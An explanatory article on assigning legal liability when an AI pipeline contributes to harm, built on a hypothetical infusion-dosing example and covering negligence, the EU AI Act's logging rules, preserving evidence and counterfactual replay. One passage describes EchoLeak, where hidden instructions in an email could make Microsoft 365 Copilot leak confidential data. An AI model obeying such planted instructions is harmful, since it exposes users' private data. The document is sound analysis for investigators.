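# Attributing liability for AI errors among human inputs and model components

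## Where errors enter an AI pipeline and what it means to be responsible

When an AI system has played a part in some harm, attributing liability means working out which people and which parts of the system contributed to it, and who is legally responsible. This draws on accident investigation, negligence and product liability law, and research into how AI models produce their outputs. Hospitals and airlines have long had accidents with many contributors. AI adds components whose behaviour nobody specified rule by rule, and a failure in one of them can look from outside like someone else's mistake.

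An injured person cannot sue an AI system. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* explains that liability must therefore fall on legal persons. Any inquiry must trace the system's output back to a person, company or public body.

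### From input to action

An AI pipeline is the chain from data and human instructions, through one or more models, to an action, including the checks people make along the way. In a hypothetical hospital, a patient needs a drug by continuous infusion. The doctor orders 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight per hour. A nurse enters the patient's weight. A vision model reads the drug's concentration from an image of the bag's label. A language model uses the order, weight and concentration to calculate how fast the pump should run. A pharmacist approves the result, and the pump delivers the drug.

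Hospitals already have some of these parts. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, recommends that hospitals' infusion pumps take their settings automatically from the health record. The review *Artificial intelligence for medication recognition and safety* covers vision systems that identify and verify medicines.

Several parties are involved in the chain, including the pump's manufacturer. A developer trains or builds a model or another AI component. Here, one firm might supply the vision model, another the language model, and a third the dosing software that joins them. The hospital is the deployer, which puts the system to use and decides its setting, limits and checks. The nurse and the pharmacist are users, who give the system its task or act on its output. The law firm A&O Shearman interprets the Taskforce's analysis to mean that these parties' duties depend heavily on the facts and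 on their place in the supply chain. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes a similar chain as layers of human intent.

Human input is anything a person supplies while the pipeline is in use, such as a figure, an instruction, a setting, a database entry or an approval. Wrong body weights are a well-documented example. Bailey, Gaunt and Grissinger (2016), in *Update on Medication Errors Associated with Incorrect Patient Weights*, reviewed 1,291 reports from Pennsylvania hospitals and found confusion between pounds and kilograms in 300. Three-quarters of the errors reached the patient, though only 11 caused recorded harm. In one harmful case, a physician entered 160 pounds as 160 kilograms. The pharmacy mixed a clot-dissolving drug for that weight, the nurses verified the dose against the same wrong figure, and the patient bled and needed a breathing tube.

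A perception error happens when a model misreads an input, such as an image, a label or a sensor signal. In a reasoning flaw, the model has correct information but draws a wrong conclusion or chooses a harmful way to reach a goal. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, distinguish more finely between failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. Their example is a coding assistant that adds payments to a website. It fails at observation if it overlooks existing code and plans a duplicate, and at decision-making if it builds its own form for card numbers when a safer ready-made one exists. These labels describe flaws that an investigator can observe in outputs, and they don't imply that the model has a human-like mind.

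Misreading can be hard to distinguish from bad reasoning in practice. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that researchers found and Microsoft then fixed. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public record does not establish whether Copilot failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's own requests or recognized the difference and complied anyway.

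A configuration error is a mistake in how people set up a system, such as in its limits, standing instructions or connections to other software. Both developers and deployers make these errors. In May 2025, a change to the standing instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. On hospital wards, the most important settings are often dose limits. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* describes how smart pumps hold a library of safe dose ranges and alert the user when a programmed dose falls outside them. This protection works only when staff use the library. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* found that 11–16% of infusions in the newborn care it examined still ran in a basic mode without the library. Users explained that it lacked many of the fluids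 they needed, so whoever stocked the library was partly responsible for nurses bypassing it.

The last failure is in the human check, when a person whose task is to catch errors lets one through. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) describes a San Francisco nurse who had an order to give a 16-year-old boy 39 antibiotic pills. She thought the number was high, so she scanned the barcode on the first pill. The system confirmed 39, but the scan compared the pills with the order, which was itself wrong. The boy took all 39 pills and had a seizure hours later.

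HSIB, the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch in England, found the same weakness in a case involving many more people. A junior doctor calculated a dose of 1,500 units of a blood thinner for a four-year-old girl who weighed 15.2 kg. On the electronic prescribing system, he selected a 15,000-unit syringe, intending to lower the dose, but forgot to do so. A pharmacist approved the order. Nurses working in pairs then checked each of five doses, and several remarked on the size. They were reassured by a note in the comment box, "as per discussion with haematology", which referred to the specialists' original, correct plan. The girl had a new bleed in the brain. HSIB distinguishes between checking that a medicine matches its prescription and verifying that the prescription is right. It also found no standard for which safety functions electronic prescribing systems must have on a children's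 ward, and warned that hospitals add risks when they configure these systems without understanding the hazards.

Each of these accidents involves more than one kind of error, and the error nearest the harm often originates earlier in the pipeline. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which covers insurance for AI agents, therefore recommends that investigators look well beyond the immediate technical failure. They should ask whether the deployer used the system for a purpose it wasn't designed for, and how the interface shaped the user's idea of what the system could do.

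### Cause, fault and liability

"Responsible" has several meanings, which are easy to confuse in arguments about AI accidents. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes being a cause of an event, having a role with duties, being legally liable and being morally answerable. Most disputes over an AI accident are about what caused the harm, who was at fault, and who must pay or face punishment, and the answers can involve different people.

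Cause is a question of fact. A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened, though lawyers have finer tests for harder cases. An accident usually has many but-for causes, and a person can be one of them without being to blame. One of the Pennsylvania reports describes a nurse who weighed a patient twice, got 62 kg both times and used that weight to set the dose of a blood thinner. A second scale later showed 72.2 kg. The nurse then stepped on the first scale herself and found it was off by 10 kg. The weight she entered caused the wrong dose, but she does not seem to have been careless.

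An NHS England document advised investigators of patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because people so readily confuse it with blame. Porter and colleagues object that nobody can learn how an injury came about without talking about causes. They have the stronger argument, since HSIB takes a no-blame approach to all its investigations and still traced step by step how the tenfold overdose happened.

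Fault, in most civil cases, means negligence: failure to take the care a reasonable person or organisation would have taken, causing foreseeable harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) sets out what an injured person in the United States must normally prove. ("Tort" is the lawyers' word for a civil wrong such as careless driving.)

- **Duty.** The defendant owed the injured person a legal obligation to take care. A driver owes reasonable care to pedestrians, while a doctor must meet the standard of the medical profession.
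- **Breach.** The defendant fell short of that standard.
- **Injury.** The person suffered harm of a kind the law recognises.
- **Causation.** The breach was a but-for cause of the injury, and the link between them was direct enough for a court to hold the defendant to it. That second part usually turns on foreseeability, meaning whether the defendant could reasonably have anticipated such an injury.

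The liability of firms far up the chain depends heavily on whether they could have foreseen the harm. A hospital that turns off a dose alarm can easily foresee an overdose, but the developer of a general-purpose language model may not know that anyone is using it to set infusion rates. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the Taskforce concluded that such developers will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms downstream.

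Someone can also be careless without causing harm. A pharmacist who signs orders without reading them is careless every time, but nobody has a claim when the orders are right.

A party can be liable for harm, meaning that it has to pay for it, without having been careless. Under strict liability, the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. The main example is product liability, under which a person injured by a defective product can recover from a commercial seller by proving the defect and the injury it caused. One justification is that a business can often bear or insure the loss more easily than the injured person can. Employers may also have to pay for the negligence of employees in the course of their work. If the nurse in the invented hospital was careless, the hospital may well have to pay.

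Ordinary damages compensate the victim rather than punish the defendant, and American courts add punitive damages only for especially bad conduct. A criminal conviction generally requires a guilty state of mind as well as a guilty act, though some regulatory offences require only the act, as Porter and colleagues note.

When people skip from one of these questions to the next, the person nearest the accident tends to suffer. Porter and colleagues argue that a clinician who uses an AI system can become a "liability sink", bearing the whole loss because they are the easiest to sue, while those who designed and configured the system escape attention. They also criticise a UNESCO recommendation that people should always be liable for AI-based decisions according to their role in the system's life cycle. In their account, liability requires a role with duties, but a system can do harm even when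 nobody in such a role has done wrong.

The opposite danger is that nobody is liable for a harm. The Law Commission of England and Wales raised this in a July 2025 discussion paper, reported by PPC Land, which said that as systems become more autonomous, there may be harms for which "no natural or legal person is liable". By contrast, SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the Taskforce's final statement finds contract, negligence and product liability largely adequate without a special regime for AI. But the Taskforce also told the Law Gazette that gaps may open where causation is hard to prove.

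### One overdose, three versions

The hypothetical infusion shows how that difficulty arises. The patient weighs 70 kg, so an order of 0.1 mg per kg per hour comes to 7 mg an hour. The bag holds 2 mg of drug per millilitre, so the pump should run at 3.5 mL an hour. Every version below has the same order and bag, with one error in the steps that determine the pump rate.

| | Correct | Version A | Version B | Version C |
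|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight entered | 70 kg | **154 kg** | 70 kg | 70 kg |
| Concentration the vision model reads | 2 mg/mL | 2 mg/mL | **1 mg/mL** | 2 mg/mL |
| Hourly dose per kg the language model applies | 0.1 mg | 0.1 mg | 0.1 mg | **0.2 mg** |
| Hourly dose on the pharmacist's screen | 7 mg | 15.4 mg | 7 mg | 14 mg |
| Pump rate per hour | 3.5 mL | 7.7 mL | 7 mL | 7 mL |
| Drug the patient receives per hour | 7 mg | 15.4 mg | 14 mg | 14 mg |

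In version A, the nurse types the weight in pounds into a field for kilograms, and both models work correctly on the wrong number. NCC MERP, a US council on preventing medication errors, warns of this mistake and gives the example of a 100 kg patient whose weight is recorded as 220. In version B, the vision model makes a perception error and reads a 2 mg/mL bag as 1 mg/mL. The language model divides correctly but gets twice the right volume. In version C, every input is right, but the language model has a reasoning flaw and applies twice the ordered dose per kilogram.

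The pharmacist approves all three, but some errors are easier to catch than others. The pharmacist could catch the error in version C by comparing the screen with the doctor's order. In version A, the calculation is correct for the weight shown, and 154 kg looks odd only to someone who has seen the patient or an earlier weight. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *Lessons from Event Reports* describes a hospital where pound-for-kilogram mistakes continued even after it bought metric-only scales. The hospital added an alert for weights that differ sharply from previous ones. In version B, the screen shows the correct 7 mg an hour for a 70 kg patient, so the pharmacist could detect the mistake only from the bag itself.

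The pump's alarm, set at 12 mg an hour, was another safeguard, but the hospital had switched it off. If left on, it would have sounded in all three versions, because it takes the drug's concentration from the pharmacy's stock record. If it had used the vision model's reading instead, it would have calculated 7 mg an hour in version B and not sounded. It is less certain that anyone would have acted on the alarm. In one Pennsylvania case, a pharmacist overrode a dose warning, and a nurse who then got an alert from the pump programmed the pump by hand, giving a patient a blood thinner at six times the intended rate.

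These differences are not apparent at the bedside. The pump runs at the same speed in versions B and C, and only a tenth faster in version A. Ezell and colleagues cite a similar problem with two crashes of the same self-driving vehicle. One involved unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign, but a coarse classification would file both as collisions with similar injuries. An incident form that recorded only the drug, the dose and the injury would also group the pump cases together, because each patient received about twice the right dose.

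## Preserving the record after an incident

An investigator can tell the three infusion accidents apart only with a record of what each part of the pipeline received and produced. Much of that record is short-lived, because a pump's memory can overwrite its oldest entries, suppliers delete logs on a schedule, and an update can replace a model overnight. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for gathering evidence from groups of AI agents, therefore grades an operator's readiness before an incident. If the operator captured nothing in sealed form, every later finding stays in the lowest grade of evidence, however diligent the investigator is.

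### The first hours

The first step is to stop overwriting data. In the hypothetical hospital, staff move the patient to another pump and set the original aside without resetting it. They keep the drug bag and its label. The IT department suspends automatic deletion in the health record and the dosing software.

The investigator then freezes the model versions and settings by turning off automatic updates, exporting the current settings (including the disabled dose alarm), and asking each developer to keep the exact model that ran. Other patients depend on the same software, and the quickest way to protect them is to change it, but doing so can destroy evidence. Suspending the software instead prevents further wrong doses and keeps the fault available for study.

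The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 26*, a deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider. The provider is the firm that puts the system on the market under its own name, here the maker of the dosing software. Under *Article 73*, the provider must investigate after a serious incident, and it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities.

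Next, the investigator copies every supplier's logs. *HANSARD* expects the evidence to be held by the model's provider, the provider of the software that coordinates the agents, the tool provider and the deployer. The common protocols do little to link these records. The Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, has no audit function, and A2A, which connects agents to each other, supplies only an identifier for matching messages. The hospital therefore has to write to all three firms, give the time of the infusion and ask each to suspend deletion. It should do so at once. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the Commission's guidance defines a deployer's duty to tell the provider "immediately" about a serious incident as a duty to do so within 24 hours. The investigator should also record how far off each system's clock is. If the pump's clock is five minutes slow,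 the infusion can appear to start before the pharmacist approved it.

The last early step is to record who held each piece of evidence. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026), which examines evidence from models that run on a user's own computer, calls for a record of every step from the first copy to the final analysis. Investigators usually also calculate a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, so a matching hash months later shows that the copy is unchanged.

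### What to log

Ezell and colleagues, whose categories of agent error appear above, also identify the evidence needed to investigate each category. They recommend storing the inputs and outputs of every component, including the filters and connecting code around the model, so that investigators can see what each contributed. The table below applies this idea to errors in an AI pipeline and adds the human checks.

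| Log entry | Question it answers | Error it helps to identify |
|---|---|---|
| Each input as entered, with its unit, the time, and the person or system that supplied it | Did a person supply a wrong figure or instruction? | Human input |
| Raw sensor data, such as the original photograph | Did the model misread a clear image, or was the image poor? | Perception |
| Exact model version and runtime settings | Which model produced the output, and had it changed recently? | Perception, reasoning, configuration |
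| Standing instructions and retrieved documents, in full | Did the model receive wrong, conflicting or hostile text? | Configuration, human input |
| Intermediate outputs of every component, including any written reasoning | At which step did a wrong value first appear? | Perception, reasoning |
| Random seed | Can an investigator repeat this run, or only produce a new one? | Reasoning |
| Tool calls and their results | What did the system do, and did the tool work? | Reasoning, faulty tool |
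| Limits and alarms, with the name of whoever last changed them | Had someone weakened a safeguard? | Configuration |
| Warnings, and the screen as the person saw it | Could the person have noticed the error? | Human check |
| Time and content of each approval, with the approver's name | What did the person approve, and after how long? | Human check |

The random seed matters because language models usually choose each word partly at random. The seed is a number that fixes those choices, and a setting called temperature controls how widely they vary. If a model gets a dose wrong once in fifty runs, an investigator who tries the same input without the seed and temperature will probably see a correct answer. Even with them, different hardware can change the output slightly. The model's written reasoning can also help locate an error, though Ezell and colleagues caution that it doesn't always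 match the process behind the answer.

An approval record with only a name and a time proves little. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns companies that an organisational chart is not evidence of human oversight. They need to show who the reviewer was, what that person had authority to decide, what should have triggered an intervention and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. For the pharmacist, the log should record the figures on the screen and how many seconds passed before the click. Two seconds would suggest that nobody checked the order. Timing staff this closely is also surveillance, which the hospital would have to justify to them.

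In the infusion example, investigators could not tell version B from version C if the log recorded only the pump rate. If it also recorded the dose shown on the pharmacist's screen, they could tell all three versions apart. They would then know which number was wrong, but not who or what caused the error.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch in the records | The software used 154 kg, but an earlier weight was 70 kg | The vision model reported 1 mg/mL, but the pharmacy's stock record has 2 mg/mL | The language model applied 0.2 mg per kg, but the doctor ordered 0.1 mg |
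| Likely error | The nurse typed pounds | The vision model misread the label | The language model reasoned badly |
| Another possible explanation | The nurse typed 70 kg and the software converted it to pounds | The pharmacy put the wrong label on the bag, and the model read it correctly | The software retrieved an outdated hospital protocol with the higher dose and told the model to follow it |
| Entry that decides between them | The figure as typed, with the unit on the screen | The original photograph | The full instructions and retrieved documents |

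Depending on the version, the alternative explanation moves suspicion from the nurse to the dosing software's maker, from the vision model's developer to the pharmacy, or from the language model's developer to whoever maintained the protocol. A system designer might drop the entries that record these alternatives to save space, since the pipeline no longer uses them once it has a pump rate.

### What the AI Act requires

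The Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification. The second is AI that is either a product covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. Dosing software that controls an infusion pump would probably belong to the second group as a medical device.

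The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to automatically record events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, throughout the system's lifetime. It sets detailed minimum contents for these records only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. This list omits inputs that produced no match, so an investigator studying a missed identification might not have the image. The article does not expressly require the infusion system to keep the label photograph.

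*Article 19*, reproduced on the site RGPD, requires providers to keep these logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) gives deployers the same duty. Both duties cover only logs under the party's own control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. If the dosing software returns only a pump rate to the hospital, the hospital has no intermediate outputs to keep.

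None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed the three articles without changing their wording. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. A private hospital could therefore use unchanged dosing software for years without a duty under the Act to keep its logs.

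The requirements may also become lighter for medical devices. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces a new provision that lets the Commission limit specific requirements where existing product law gives equal or better protection. The Commission must define those cases by 2 August 2027. The provision covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the duty to build in logging and the provider's duty to keep logs. It does not cover the deployer's duty to keep logs under Article 26.

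For medical devices, Article 73 of the AI Act requires incident reports only for breaches of fundamental-rights law. An overdose would instead come under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has a similar rule against altering a device before telling the authorities.

The omnibus also lets the AI Office, part of the Commission, order a company to retain all data and documents needed to check its compliance. This power covers systems whose provider, or another firm in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, so it could apply to a leading AI company's own assistant. That category excludes Annex I products such as the pump. The power also covers AI in very large online platforms and search engines.

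Technical standards should eventually specify what a good log contains, but they are unfinished. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, the main international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use with a risk management system. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the standard had just reached the final-draft stage. StandICT.eu still lists it as a final draft, but *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, already gives it a 2026 date.

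Europe is preparing its own edition of the logging standard. The European standards committee's project page, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, forecast publication in June 2027, which would be less than six months before the Annex III duties begin. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a separate European draft on logging, went to national members for comment in May.

### Duties to courts

A duty to preserve evidence can arise well before the AI Act's logging rules take effect. In US federal courts, a party that expects litigation must take reasonable steps to keep relevant electronic information. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies if the party fails to do so and the lost information cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm, such as letting the jury hear about the missing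 logs.

A judge can impose severe penalties only if a party destroyed information intending to deprive the other side of it. The judge can then tell the jury to presume that the lost information was unfavourable to that party, or decide the case against it. A hospital that forgot to suspend a 30-day deletion schedule would face milder measures than one that wiped a pump's data to hide an overdose. In England, lawyers must tell their clients to preserve documents as soon as litigation is contemplated, including electronic files due for routine deletion.

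Duties to preserve records mainly bind the parties to a case. A model developer that nobody has sued may keep deleting its records, which is another reason for the hospital to write to its suppliers on the first day.

Courts can also order preservation directly, and these orders can affect people outside the dispute. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted them as evidence in copyright suits. The order covered conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

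A preserved file still has to satisfy the rules of evidence. *CUSTOS* (2026), a design for secure computer networks that keep forensic records, explains that US rules allow a qualified person to certify that an electronic record or copy is authentic, with notice to the other side. Hashes and digital signatures help show that a record is authentic, but they don't make it admissible by themselves. The design also starts preserving evidence before any destructive response to an attack, such as wiping a compromised machine.

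### Records for AI agents

An AI agent uses tools such as a browser or a payment account, so part of the evidence lies outside the model. Ezell and colleagues want developers to record the state of a tool before, during and after the agent uses it, including, for a shopping agent, the contents of the cart. They also want to know how the agent got access, for example with the user's password or through its own account. A log of browser screenshots could miss a permission that the user granted in an earlier session.

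One proposal separates the incident report from the fuller record behind it. The report would include the exact model version, a description of the tools and a redacted activity log. The developer and deployer would keep complete logs, training information and a history of changes to the system, and share them with investigators on request.

Newer designs focus on how to capture the record. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for AI agents, is meant to show what data crossed the network and where it went, in addition to what the agent's software logged. This could reveal a tool call missing from the agent's own log. The documentation lists some capabilities as working and others as experimental or planned.

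*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) examines a narrower gap in agent logs. After an automated bank transfer, an investigator may want to know where the agent got the destination account. The agent's explanation may cite one of its inputs as "in-3". Unless the log preserves which record had that identifier in that run, the investigator can only guess. Even if the guess is right and several experts agree on it, the evidence doesn't establish it. The same gap would matter in version C if the language model cited "document 2" as its source for the higher dose.

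*HANSARD* applies similar caution to the whole investigation. It sorts evidence into tiers and doesn't let evidence from the lower tiers, which is plentiful and easy to collect, support blame against a named party. This is a sensible safeguard against blaming the nearest person, since a pharmacist's approval is easier to log than an error inside a model. It also means many investigations would end without naming anyone.

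Public databases can't make up for missing private logs. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogued 487 agent-related events disclosed since 2022, because general databases rarely capture how agent failures happen. In 336 of the records, an agent built on generative AI acted, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. That percentage depends on what the registry collects, which includes researchers' demonstrations, so it doesn't measure how often agents cause harm in use. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes AI incident analysis as still at an early stage. One method it covers uses language models to infer possible causes from incident reports. These inferences can suggest where to look but can't replace the missing logs.

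### How records fail, and what the remedies cost

The injured patient usually holds none of the evidence. The hospital has the records of settings and approvals, the firms have the rest, and any of them may be sued. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have little incentive to share their findings and that legal uncertainty discourages organisations from documenting incidents. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect company lawyers to push for less candour, because honest warnings become evidence that a harm was foreseeable. Car makers can also hold the data after a crash, as in a dispute over Tesla's records.

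Courts can order disclosure, including under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, but this takes time and incurs legal fees, and the logs may be gone before an order arrives. A contract can secure access earlier. Article 25(4) of the AI Act, as rewritten by the omnibus, requires a high-risk system's provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. The agreement would help the maker of the dosing software get information from the two model developers, but it gives the patient no direct rights. A hospital that wants logs for its own investigations should negotiate for them before it buys the software.

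A model reached over the internet can also change or disappear. *NovaFabric* treats running such a model again as a new experiment, because the provider may have altered it since the accident. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers give investigators secure access to the same version, including its internal workings in serious cases. Developers would then have to store old models, maintain the software that runs them and protect valuable secrets while outsiders examine the models. A hospital could instead run a downloadable model on its own computers and keep an exact copy, but it would have to maintain and secure the model.

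If records are kept only briefly, they may be deleted before anyone connects an injury to an AI system. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. A hospital might choose such an agreement to protect patients' privacy, and so lose the supplier's copy of the evidence. Even the AI Act's six-month retention period is short compared with the three years an injured person in England generally has to sue.

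Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping records longer for agents in risky settings, even before anyone reports an incident. For an infusion system, storage would cost little. A hospital that photographed 500 bags a day at 2 megabytes each would add about 365 gigabytes a year. Protecting years of medical data from theft or misuse would be a larger burden than storing it.

Logs are also easy to alter. A common protection is to include each entry's hash in the next entry, so that changing an entry breaks the chain from that point on. But someone who controls the whole log can recalculate the chain after changing it. The operator therefore has to store a hash of the log somewhere it can't later edit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes a blockchain for this purpose. *HANSARD* has each organisation regularly publish a Merkle root, a single value made by hashing entries in pairs and then hashing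 the results in pairs until one remains. The organisation can then prove that an entry was in a log of a million by supplying only about 20 other hashes.

Publishing a fingerprint doesn't prevent an operator from writing a false entry. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an operator's log to a logbook that an aircraft's crew writes, and proposes adding something closer to a flight recorder. This would require a secure chip, not made by the operator, to measure the software writing the log, and an independent party to check the result. The chip can show that the expected software wrote the log, but it would help to authenticate the nurse's entry of 154 even if that number was wrong.

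Privacy and trade secrets can block access even to a complete, trustworthy record. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* notes that chat logs often contain medical or financial details shared in confidence, and that investigators working under a warrant must stay within its scope. As a partial solution, *HANSARD* proposes that organisations keep the inexpensive fingerprints for years and disclose the contents only under legal process. A court could authenticate a log without seeing the model behind it. However, the fingerprints would outlast the logs, and nobody can reconstruct a deleted label photograph from its fingerprint.

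Ezell and colleagues propose giving investigators full logs and the public a redacted version. Redaction protects patients and companies, but few outsiders could then check the investigators' conclusions. Ezell and colleagues also warn that regulators may lack the technical expertise to analyse the incidents themselves, and suggest partial public releases and regular reports on incident trends.

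## Finding which step caused the harm

A log can show that the weight the nurse gave, the label reading or the dose per kilogram was wrong, but not that the right figure would have kept the patient safe, because later steps sometimes make up for an error. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) tested this on AI agents that look up documents before answering. The agents recovered from about 70% of the false facts planted at the first two depths of a search, but from only 27% at the third. An investigator therefore has to change the suspect figure and see whether the outcome changes.

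### Replaying the accident

A replay is a second run of the recorded pipeline with one element changed. The investigator restores every component to its state just before the suspect step, corrects that step and lets the later steps run again. If the harm disappears, the error was a but-for cause. For the infusion, the hospital would run the pump into a measuring flask instead of a patient.

The table shows how much drug the pump would deliver per hour in each replay, assuming the pharmacist approves every time. The last two rows show whether the alarm, set at 12 mg an hour, would sound.

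| What the investigator changes | Version A (wrong weight) | Version B (misread label) | Version C (wrong dose per kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.4 mg | 14 mg | 14 mg |
| Weight set to 70 kg | **7 mg** | 14 mg | 14 mg |
| Concentration set to 2 mg/mL | 15.4 mg | **7 mg** | 14 mg |
| Dose set to 0.1 mg per kg | 15.4 mg | 14 mg | **7 mg** |
| Alarm on, using the pharmacy's stock record | Sounds | Sounds | Sounds |
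| Alarm on, using the vision model's reading | Sounds | Silent | Sounds |

In each version, only one correction brings the dose back to 7 mg. The disabled alarm is a second but-for cause in all three, provided someone would have acted on it. If the alarm had calculated the dose from the vision model's reading, it would have caught the error in versions A and C but not B, so the hospital's decision to switch it off would have made no difference to the patient in B.

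The investigator also has to decide how far back to start the replay. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, distinguish between correcting what an agent sees and undoing what an error has already done to the world. Suppose the dosing software had also copied the 154 kg into the pump's settings. Correcting the weight only in the language model's instructions would leave the pump's copy wrong. To measure the whole effect of the nurse's entry, the investigator has to start the replay before the nurse typed it.

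Before changing anything, the investigator should run the pipeline unchanged and compare the result with the record. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that even a copy that appears identical to the original can fail this check. They ran a fixed program in place of an AI model, with tools that failed at random, and saved the software test environment at 24 points. The restored copies had the same digital fingerprints as the originals, yet they diverged from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

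The snapshots had omitted the position in the stream of random numbers that determined which tools failed. Once the researchers restored it, all 24 matched. Two easier checks would have missed the problem, because the copies agreed with one another and the final grade was the same in every run.

An unchanged replay also shows how often the harm would disappear by luck. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a simulated online shop in which AI agents handle refunds, recalls and stock corrections. After a failure, another model chooses one action to replace, and the agent continues from there five times. The paper compares these runs with five in which the agent repeats its original action at the same point. Agents that repeated their original action at a randomly chosen step still succeeded in 27.7% of continuations. Without that comparison, a random guess at the cause would seem to repair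 more than a quarter of the runs.

### Models that answer differently each time

Because language models choose words partly at random, one replay is weak evidence. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an investigator of version A runs the pipeline 100 times with each weight. With 154 kg, the language model flags a conflict with the patient's records and requests a new weight in 30 runs, and it proposes an overdose in the other 70. With 70 kg, it makes an error and proposes an overdose in 2 runs.

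Only 2 in 100 runs go wrong with the right weight, so at most 2 of the 70 overdoses would have happened anyway. The other 68 needed the wrong weight. As a share of all the overdoses with the wrong weight, that is

(0.70 − 0.02) / 0.70 = 0.97

This is the excess fraction. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper first published in 2000, proved that it equals the probability of causation under two assumptions. (They call it the "probability of necessity": the chance that the harm would not have happened without the error, given that both occurred.)

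- **Exogeneity.** Nothing else that affects the outcome varies with the error. A replay satisfies this if the investigator sets the weight and keeps the same model version and settings. Ordinary hospital statistics might not, because nurses may mistype more often on busy wards, where pharmacists also check less carefully.
- **Monotonicity.** The error never prevents the harm. This could fail in the example. A weight of 154 kg might prompt the model to ask for a new one in a run where, given 70 kg, it would have made a slip.

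*Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) explains that the excess fraction becomes a lower bound if monotonicity is the only assumption that fails. The 2 overdoses with the right weight might then correspond to 2 of the 30 runs in which the wrong weight did no harm. In that case, all 70 overdoses would have needed the wrong weight, so the probability lies between 0.97 and 1.

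Civil courts generally ask whether something is more likely than not. The excess fraction reaches 50% when the error doubles the risk, but a smaller increase doesn't prove that the error was harmless. If 40 of the 100 runs with the right weight had ended in an overdose, the fraction would be (0.70 − 0.40) / 0.70 = 0.43. Without monotonicity, the probability that the error caused the overdose could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.86. More replays would not narrow that range, because nobody can observe the same run with both weights.

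More replays reduce sampling error. With 100 runs on each side, using the unfavourable ends of the 95% confidence intervals for the 70 and the 2 still gives about 0.88. It may also be unclear from the log whether the error occurred. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) multiplies the probability of causation by the probability that the exposure occurred, given the harm. An investigator who is 80% sure that the software used 154 kg would get 0.80 × 0.97 = 0.78.

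Someone with the original random seed and an exact copy of the model could try to replay the actual run with only the weight changed. But changing the weight changes the text the model writes, and once the text differs, the same random numbers no longer select comparable words. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that exact replay may not be possible for models that a supplier runs on its own servers.

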